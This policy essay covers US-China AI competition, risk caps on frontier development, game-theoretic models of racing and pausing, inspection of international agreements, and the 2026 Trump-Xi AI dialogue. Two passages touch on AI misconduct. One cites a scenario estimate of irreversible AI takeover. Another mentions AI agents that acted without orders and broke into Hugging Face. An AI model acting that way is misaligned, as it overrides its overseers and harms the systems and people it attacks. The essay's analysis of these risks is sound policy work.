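Strange Loop Canon doubts that Chinese progress currently depends on espionage or stolen weights. If it also depends little on distillation, China might catch up in four to eight months instead of a year. Alexander's estimate of one to two years is longer, but he based it on computing power, not on the models themselves. Kimi K3 beat American models in front-end coding tests in July, which fits the shorter estimates better, at least for that skill.

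Security also affects the lead. The AI Futures Project says American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they race to superhuman AI before they can secure it, China might soon have it too. Slowing capabilities research while urgently improving security could therefore leave the United States further ahead when it matters most. Alexander makes a similar point about SB 53, which requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights.

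If China came close to overtaking the United States, American companies could speed up again. That option makes a domestic slowdown less risky, provided officials can tell how close China is. If China kept its best model secret, they might find out too late.

### What a lead buys

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains how a lead in models would let China dominate democracies militarily. Different countries can lead in cyberattack, robotics, manufacturing and the use of AI in hospitals. Besides models, AI-driven drones require minerals, factories, trained engineers and military units that know how to use them.

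A six-month lead matters more in some fields than in others. A new tool for breaking into computers can be useful as soon as it works, so even a short lead could be serious if the other side had no defense. A better model for designing aircraft saves some time in a program that still takes years. Alexander describes China's strategy as accepting a lag in models and getting ahead in applications. A slightly weaker model that runs factories and drones could be worth more to a government than a stronger one that mostly answers questions.

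The growth forecasts described earlier give a rough estimate of what a six-month delay would cost. If AI accounts for the whole gap between forecast US growth of 2.5% a year and the 1.7% baseline, getting its benefits six months late would leave output about 0.4% lower, or roughly $115 billion a year. In LEAP's rapid-progress scenario, where growth reaches 5% instead of 2%, the loss would be about 1.5% of output, or more than $400 billion.

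These sums are large compared with the cost of compliance, but they overstate the cost of pacing, because businesses could keep adopting the models already on sale. They also measure the cost of delay, which Americans would bear even without competition from China. Falling behind China would bring further losses in exports, influence and security, and nobody has a good estimate of those.

How long an advantage lasts depends on the kind of technology AI turns out to be. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that Thomas Edison grew rich from electricity without changing the balance of power, and that every developed country now has it. If AI is similar, second place, which Strange Loop Canon compares to being Europe, is tolerable.

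A reader of the Strange Loop Canon essay questioned whether even self-improving AI would give its first builder a permanent win. Suppose the leader's AI doubles in capability three times every three months, and a rival's AI starts six months later but doubles four times every three months. The rival catches up 18 months after it starts. The early start might still be decisive, but only if the leader used those months to protect its lead, for example by buying up chips or sabotaging the rival.

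A very large lead also creates a danger. Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that China might move against Taiwan or attack American interests if it thought American companies were about to reach human-level AI.

### A cap on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project's simpler proposals limit how companies use their computing power. One would reserve 70% for serving customers and 25% for published safety research. The group would prefer to limit the risk itself, if regulators could run such a system well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's plans for the coming period, and the government would set a maximum. The group's example is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month.

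This is extremely high by ordinary standards. US aviation rules, as the group points out, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group chose its own figure to fit an illustrative scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything in 18 months. In that scenario, the transition carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and the cap would reduce the chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

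A risk cap rewards companies for becoming safer as well as for slowing down. A developer could stay under it by choosing a less efficient design that is easier to monitor. But assessors would have to put a number on the danger, which METR's existing assessments do not do. Companies would press for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a developer it disliked.

### Keeping both the cap and the lead

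Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator could promise to limit both danger and delay. In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. The main example uses the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario and caps the hazard at about 4.9% a month for the whole industry, or 1.6% for each of three companies. No advance may arrive more than 12 months late, because China would need about a year to catch up.

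Without any safety research, just running the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the cap. To meet the cap, researchers therefore have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If all computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so they would need just over 17 months. They have 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay.

Whether this leaves plenty of time depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. The calculation uses a productivity value that Gan fitted to the scenario. If the true value is below 57% of that (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can keep both promises.

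In practice the research must be more productive than that, because the developer also needs computing power to build the models. Gan's solution is for the developer to devote all its computing power to safety research for 12 months, then follow its original path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after a year the developer has four times as much, and research on stronger models needs an eighth of it instead of half. The rest continues to go to safety. This works if the productivity of safety research is at least 69% of the fitted value.

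At that minimum, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. The five-year figure makes the policy look easier than it is, because customers get nothing at all for the first 30 months. Cheaper versions exist if safety research is more productive:

| Policy | Productivity of safety research (fitted value = 100%) | Catastrophe risk | Five-year services lost | Two-year services lost |
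|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None | None |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 69% | 8% | 13% | All |
| The same | 100% | 2% | 13% | All |
| Cheapest policy of this type that keeps both promises, starting with 7.5 months of safety research | 100% | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

Knowing that safety research works well would therefore cut the five-year cost from 13% to about 4%. If it works badly, staying under the risk cap would mean losing the lead, because China would catch up long before the delay ended. In Gan's simulation of a simple risk cap, without the opening year of safety research, the delay is 25 months if safety research is half as productive as the fitted value and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

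Slowing down could add danger if safety research achieved nothing, because a company would spend more time running each risky model without learning how to control it. In the example, a rule that reserved most computing power for customers and safety would raise the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points.

Gan's main example favors an early pause, whereas Bostrom would wait until a system capable of superintelligence exists. They differ because they make different assumptions about how much safety researchers can learn early on. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of the early findings become obsolete, Gan's best starting date for a 12-month pause moves to the tenth month. Waiting until then lowers the risk by only about three percentage points more than pausing at once.

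The numbers are much less certain than the logic. The 18 months, the 75% risk, the year's lead and the productivity of safety research are all one group's judgments. Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan chose it so that a year's pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Rerunning the example with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% leaves the required productivity unchanged, but only because Gan tightens the cap in proportion.

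China appears in the model only as a fixed deadline. If American companies slowed, a real rival might race harder or slow down too. The model also lets a developer's computing power keep doubling whether or not the developer has customers. A company with no sales for 30 months would struggle to pay for the chips, so the government or very patient investors would have to.

### Does safety help AI spread?

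If safety measures made people more willing to use AI, the resulting growth would offset part of their cost. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) denies that safer development has to be slower. It proposes avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate competently later.

Scholars disagree about whether the AI Act will have this effect. Niestadt cites research by Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who think the Act could increase public trust and give companies the legal clarity to innovate with confidence. Luca Holst and colleagues worry that some of its transparency requirements could hold back innovation, and they want legislators to define "transparency". Both views are largely predictions, because the rules for high-risk uses have not taken effect.

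Europe's experience so far suggests that unclear rules are a large part of the problem. Technical standards and guidance were late, so companies faced a heavier burden than the European Commission had expected. When the Commission asked for evidence, small and medium-sized businesses wanted guidance, support and simpler procedures more than changes to the law.

Customers do not obviously reward safety. Programmers on Cursor often switched between models, which suggests they wanted the best performance. Strange Loop Canon regards much of AI safety as ordinary engineering, such as stopping a model from inventing facts, which companies have good commercial reasons to do anyway. It is harder to sell customers safeguards that protect other people from misuse.

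Preventing accidents is a better reason for the industry to accept safety rules. Alexander warns that even a small AI disaster could cause a panic like the one that changed aviation after September 11, 2001. The nuclear industry lost heavily after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when Japan took all its reactors offline for a time and Germany decided to close its own.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an accident that would lead governments to halt frontier development for a year, and a safety rule cuts that chance in half. The rule would then save an average of about nine days of development for every year it was in force. If the rule slowed developers by less than 2.5%, they would make more progress with it than without it, even before counting the people the accident would have harmed.

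## Whether rival states can hold back together, and what they should trade for it

American companies can slow down alone only until China catches up, so a longer slowdown would need China's agreement. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

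### When two rivals would both stop

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models an AI race in which each team chooses once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. In this model, the danger can grow as teams learn more about one another's abilities. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Here, splitting the same resources among more companies increases the share that goes to speed. Above a critical market size, companies race to build AGI even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

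In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) added the chance to watch a rival and respond. In their model, two developers improve their technology at the same speed until they stop for good. A developer's profits rise with its own technology and fall as its rival's improves. Improving the technology risks a disaster that would end all profits, and this risk disappears once both have stopped.

A developer continues as long as the proportional gain from advancing is larger than the hazard. Suppose another year of work would raise all its future profits by 3% if its rival stood still. With a hazard of 2% a year, its expected profits are multiplied by 1.03 × 0.98, a gain of about 1%, so it continues. With a hazard of 4%, they are multiplied by 1.03 × 0.96, a loss of about 1%, so it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

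Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each developer sees at once when the other stops, and both know that their rival is rational, neither goes past the point where the two rates are equal, which here is a hazard of 3%. A developer that stops at that point knows that its rival will notice and would gain nothing by continuing alone.

Even with perfect information, competition prolongs the race. Suppose that 2 percentage points of the 3% gain come from a better product and 1 point from taking the rival's customers. Without the contest for customers, both developers would stop at a hazard of 2%. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and doubles every year, it reaches 2% after 12 months and 3% after 19. Rivalry therefore adds about seven months of development when the hazard is highest.

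### Slow news and distrust

Real developers learn about their rivals late. Suppose the hazard stays at 4% a year, a year's progress still adds 3% to a developer's profits, a year of its rival's progress takes away 1%, and the discount rate is 10%. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give each outcome the following value to a developer:

| Outcome | Value in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
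| It stops first, and its rival notices after a year on average and stops too | 9.6 |
| Both race until disaster strikes | 8.3 |
| It stops, and its rival never does | 6.7 |

A developer does better by stopping first than by racing if its rival is sure to follow. In this example, that remains true until the rival's average delay in noticing exceeds about six years and eight months. With longer delays, both developers can get stuck in a race to disaster because neither gains by stopping alone. Both could still stop, but their incentives don't guarantee it.

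Distrust does more harm than slow news here. Suppose each developer fears that the other is a reckless type that never stops. With an average delay of one year, stopping first is worth 9.57 if the rival follows and 6.67 if it doesn't, while racing is worth about 8.33. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the rival will follow is at least 57.5%. If trust is lower than that, the only stable outcome is that both developers race until disaster strikes. Higher trust quickly makes endless racing less likely. If the odds that the rival is rational are three times the minimum, the chance that two rational developers still race forever is at most one in nine.

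Better detection can at first make rivals less likely to stop. Two rivals might agree to stop on a certain date, but each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. When detection is slow, waiting for confirmation means a long exposure to the hazard, so keeping to the date is the better choice. Faster detection makes waiting less dangerous, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow becomes the better choice only when detection is faster still.

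Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which racing is extremely dangerous and trust is very low. Each side sees only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If one period in their model is a year, a race would last about a year on average before disaster. When news of a stop takes more than about 28 months on average to reach the other side, both can still stop on an agreed date. When it takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race. When it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A treaty might avoid the middle range if inspectors confirmed both stops on the same day, so that neither side could gain by waiting.

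The model describes companies. States come up only in a footnote, which suggests that the model may also apply to competition between the United States and China. Governments differ from the model's developers in at least two ways. They can restart a program they have stopped, whereas the proof relies on stopping being permanent. Fudenberg and Koh say that threats to resume could prolong a race or help both sides stop earlier. Governments also have to live with systems that already exist. If those systems stay dangerous after development ends, stopping doesn't lower the hazard, so even a high hazard gives nobody a reason to stop unless it is rising.

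Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the two countries as players who might each move first to avoid losing to the other, and tries to explain why both accelerate while acknowledging the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that the main reason to race is to prevent a rival from gaining decisive power, and that an agreement to hold back would serve the same purpose with less risk. This argument is convincing only if each country can tell whether the other is keeping its word.

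### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides verification into locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that a model's safety test results are genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that a government or company declare its large computing clusters and what they are doing, and that inspectors check that permitted work accounts for all the computing. The proposal focuses on chips because inspectors can account for them less intrusively than for electricity or algorithms.

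This kind of bookkeeping covers only large-scale computing. If researchers found a way to train a dangerous model on a small cluster, inspectors could count every large data center and still miss the model.

Inspection also carries a security risk, because a country that opens its data centers to show it is complying may reveal military work or commercial secrets. Political scientists who study arms control give this as one reason arms control agreements are rare. It applies strongly to AI because the same chips serve customers, armies and researchers.

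### Why an agreement could run out of time

Inspectors have to find cheating early enough for the other country to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how that requirement changes during a pause. In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind the leader and would catch up in a year if the leader alone stopped.

In Gan's main example, each country gets a value of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country cheats while the other keeps pausing, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0.

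Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2*p*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught in time. This equals 2.5, the value of complying, when *p* is about 32%, so inspectors can deter a country from cheating even if they would probably not catch it in time. But at that level of monitoring, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so the arrangement offers little protection against a leader who misjudges the odds.

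The difficulty grows because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. In the example, computing power doubles every six months, so a secret program that starts later progresses faster. Although the visible gap between the countries' models stays the same, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two.

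With less time to catch a cheat, inspectors have to work harder. The monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country 0.86 at the start and 1.8 after two years. The pause is worth only 1.5 more to each country than a race, so at some point neither will pay for enough monitoring to sustain it. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
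|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to resume after catching a cheat | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs, so the months are illustrations, not forecasts. The mechanism behind them is more reliable. It depends on computing power growing while models stay frozen, so an agreement that also froze computing power would stop it. That is a good argument for limiting new data centers as well as training runs, especially during the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project proposes.

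Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation more valuable to both countries. In the table, it lowers the assumed risk of catastrophe during the pause from 10% to 6.8%, which alone adds more than six months. It should also be easy to agree on, since neither country gives up military or commercial strength by making its own systems safer.

A threat to resume racing deters cheating only if it is believable. Gan also ran the example with the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where racing has an 80% chance of causing catastrophe. A leader that believed this figure would rather let its rival cheat than restart the race. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, so the threat becomes believable after about six months, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. Governments that take the danger most seriously may therefore find it hardest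 to enforce a deal at first.

### What a joint pause could achieve

In that scenario, a two-year joint pause with safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. The 7% figure depends on the assumption that whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other's systems as well as its own. If the follower keeps developing with its weaker safety research after the leader finishes, the chance after the same pause is 79%. Negotiators should therefore care at least as much about what happens when a pause ends as about the pause itself.

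Holding back alone can raise the risk of catastrophe, depending on how a country does it. Gan tested a limit on monthly risk like the one described earlier. With no foreign rival in the model, the limit lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a rival racing at full speed, the same limit raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 97%. The limit slows the leader late in the process, when models are most dangerous, and lets a less careful rival catch up. A one-year pause by the leader at the beginning, with safety research continuing, lowers the worldwide chance to 29%.

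These results weaken the case for a unilateral risk cap more than the case for unilateral restraint in general. They also rest on the assumption that the follower keeps racing whatever the leader does.

### The case for keeping safety out of other bargains

Negotiators who want China's cooperation have to decide what, if anything, to offer for it. Several writers on China say that safety should not be traded for other concessions. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg Opinion column, argues that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips" and that talks about them must stay separate from the economic contest. Thorbecke would consider the talks successful if each side learned what the other fears and what the other is doing about those fears.

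*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) explains why trading concessions for safety work might not work. Making AI safe is difficult and the problem keeps changing, so progress requires people who want to solve it. A government that promises safety work in return for chips has an incentive to do as little as it can. Sheehan, who studies China's AI industry at the Carnegie Endowment, would walk away from talks if Chinese officials wanted only looser chip controls.

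Sheehan expects self-interest to drive most safety decisions. The American and Chinese governments would each test and regulate AI because an accident would hurt their own people and threaten their power, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Talks would help by spreading good methods and showing each side that the other takes the risks seriously. He thinks an American technique that made Chinese models 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing.

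China's record gives this some support. Sheehan points out that Beijing already requires companies to register and test models, and that its rules didn't slow innovation dramatically. But those rules began as a way to control information. Thorbecke cites findings by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release in the past year. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

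Self-interest best motivates precautions that do little to weaken a country's competitive position. A government will spend money to stop its own models from helping terrorists, whatever its rival does. It has much less reason to give up a lead, or a chance of one, unless its rival does the same. Parallel action could therefore produce good testing in both countries while the race between them continues.

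The two sides wanted different things from the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted Washington to lift export controls. The talks made no meaningful progress. Carnegie recommends rejecting any "chips for safety" deal. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, likewise want to keep export controls out of the talks, along with open-source policy and access to American models. They would limit the talks to exchanging technical practices.

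### The case for a package

A package deal can give a reluctant government a reason to sign. Suppose a pause agreement would be worth 3 to the United States but −1 to China, which would lose a chance to catch up. China would refuse it. If the United States added a tariff cut worth −1 to itself and 2 to China, the United States would gain 2 overall and China 1, so both would do better than if they negotiated the two issues separately.

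Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations has proposed such a trade. He told The Wire China that he supported chip controls in January 2023, when it seemed plausible that they would give the United States a big lead. He has since concluded that they failed. According to Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*, he would scrap the controls in exchange for a joint strategy to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and rogue states, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

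Mark Beall also saw room for a deal when Trump went to Beijing in May 2026. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already named weaponization and runaway AI as two risks that needed the leaders' attention.

The two camps disagree partly because they have different kinds of promises in mind. Sheehan's objection is persuasive about research and careful engineering, which outsiders can't easily judge. It is less persuasive about promises to declare a data center, admit an inspector or stop a large training run. A country can keep promises like these even if it does so grudgingly, and an inspector can check whether it has.

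Even when inspectors can check the result, offering concessions for safety measures gives a government a reason to hold back measures it would otherwise have taken for its own protection. If the safety agreement is tied to trade, either side could also threaten to leave the agreement whenever it lost a dispute over soybeans or steel. Such deals are therefore most useful for burdensome steps that a country would clearly not take on its own.

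Tariff cuts are safer to trade for a pause than chips, because Washington can restore a tariff within weeks if China breaks its word but cannot recall chips that have already reached Chinese data centers. Supplying chips could also shorten the pause. In Gan's model, a follower with more computing power of its own is harder to deter. If the follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace instead of 13%, and it learns correspondingly less from the leader, the agreement lasts 8 months instead of 18.9. At 42%, it lasts 2.5 months.

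Chip access is still leverage, because China wants it and the United States controls much of it. Leasing China computing power in a data center outside its borders would preserve more of that leverage than selling it chips, since the owner could cut off access. But Beijing would see that too, and might value a lease much less than a sale.

### China's fear of containment

Many Chinese officials suspect that AI safety is a pretext for holding their country back. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account connected to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned beforehand that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. In July, Xi Jinping called for keeping AI "always under human control" but objected to "overstretching the national security concept".

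The suspicion has a basis, since the United States has justified blacklists and chip controls on national security grounds, and a limit on AI development would also protect the American lead. Beall remarked to someone in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken over a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

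This makes it harder to separate safety from other issues. American officials see a meeting that excludes export controls as a technical discussion, but their Chinese counterparts may see it as a request to accept new limits while the old ones stay in place. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* observes that China seemed to regard the 2024 talks as one pillar of a more stable relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas Washington treated them as a specialized channel for managing risk.

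Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University takes a position between the two. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls for practical cooperation alongside competition. The two governments would not need a general settlement or much trust, but they would have to keep talking about AI while they quarrel over other issues. Their record on climate change suggests how difficult that is.

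### An oasis in a desert

In September 2021 John Kerry, President Biden's climate envoy, went to Tianjin to ask China for stronger climate commitments. He wanted to keep climate change separate from disputes over trade, technology and human rights. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told him by video that the Americans hoped climate cooperation could be an oasis, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too.

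For a while, Kerry's approach seemed to work. Ten weeks later, the two countries issued a joint declaration at the Glasgow climate conference. Then Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and China suspended the climate talks and several military channels. The talks resumed after Biden met Xi in Bali that November. At their next meeting, in November 2023, the two leaders renewed their climate initiatives and restored military communication, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) ranked among the most successful outcomes for the White House.

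Wang's warning was partly right. China used climate talks as leverage by suspending them, even though climate change threatened China too. But the suspension lasted only a few months, and China kept building solar panels throughout for its own reasons. This fits Sheehan's view that the most important decisions happen inside each country.

A break of a few months in AI talks would do more harm when models are improving as fast as they are now. It would be worst if it cut off emergency communication during a crisis, when both countries need it most. After the US military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China had declined a call from the American defense secretary.

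Negotiators could borrow a modest version of linkage from this history. They could let the wider relationship determine how ambitious the talks are, while both governments publicly commit to keeping the emergency line open whatever happens. Neither could force the other to answer, but a government that broke its public promise would face at least some consequences.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026

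Official talks on AI stopped after Geneva. Trump and Xi agreed to revive them when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before Xi's return visit to Washington in September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two sides to discuss slowing down, but the leaders agreed to much less.

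The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the official American account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares its wording on AI with the text from China's State Council. Both texts establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

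The two governments even used different names for the subject. The White House used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, and said the leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text still said "AI". The difference is harmless here, but a treaty would have to define much harder terms, such as what counts as a large training run.

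At the summit, China also agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and the two countries promised to keep working on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts on $30 billion* (2026) called the cuts, which would apply to that value of goods in each direction, the clearest breakthrough. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

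AI appeared alongside tariffs and coal in one diplomatic package, but the published text on AI does not make either government's promises conditional on trade. Nothing public shows that either side made concessions to get the AI channel, so AI and trade were loosely linked at most. The trade terms may have created the goodwill for the AI terms, or each may have happened without the other.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Neither country accepted a limit on training, a shared safety standard or inspections. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the two governments have taken a small step toward better information but have not moved toward stopping.

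An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents acting without orders, like those that broke into Hugging Face, attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might reasonably suspect the US government. American officials could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened, which could help both sides shut the agents down. This would work only if they already knew the agents were American and Chinese officials believed them.

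By mid-November the governments had published few details. Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel's value will depend largely on those choices and on what triggers an alert. Warnings sent only after a confirmed disaster will come too late, but officials may stop reading them if every failed test triggers one.

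### Selling chips for a share of the revenue

The United States has already used its chip controls to bargain for money. In August 2025, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in exchange for export licenses. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The government did not ask Beijing for anything on AI safety in either announcement.

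A 25% share of $10 billion in H200 sales would bring the US government $2.5 billion. That is a small sum for a government, and the chips could noticeably narrow the American advantage in computing power. The case for the sales therefore has to rest on other possible benefits, such as keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology and giving Nvidia more money for research, neither of which makes China's AI safer.

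The deals also complicate both sides of the argument over linkage. Carnegie and Sheehan want Washington to treat export controls as a security matter that is not open to negotiation. Washington will find that harder to argue convincingly after putting a price on its licenses. Chinese officials who suspect that "national security" is a cover for seeking commercial advantage can cite the revenue share as evidence.

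Supporters of a package have a different problem, which is that once Washington licenses a chip for cash, it can no longer offer that chip in exchange for inspections. It is also unclear how much Beijing would concede for access to American chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in its H20 chip and discouraged companies from buying it, partly because China wants its own chip industry to grow. If Beijing prefers Chinese chips even when American ones are available, access to Nvidia's chips gives Washington less bargaining power than Mallaby assumes.

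Washington could have attached safety conditions to the same licenses, such as requiring buyers to report large training runs or to let inspectors confirm where the chips were and how they were being used. Some Chinese companies would have refused, and Beijing might have forbidden the others to accept. Even so, Washington would have learned how much inspection China was willing to accept in return for computing power, which it cannot learn by taking a share of Nvidia's revenue.
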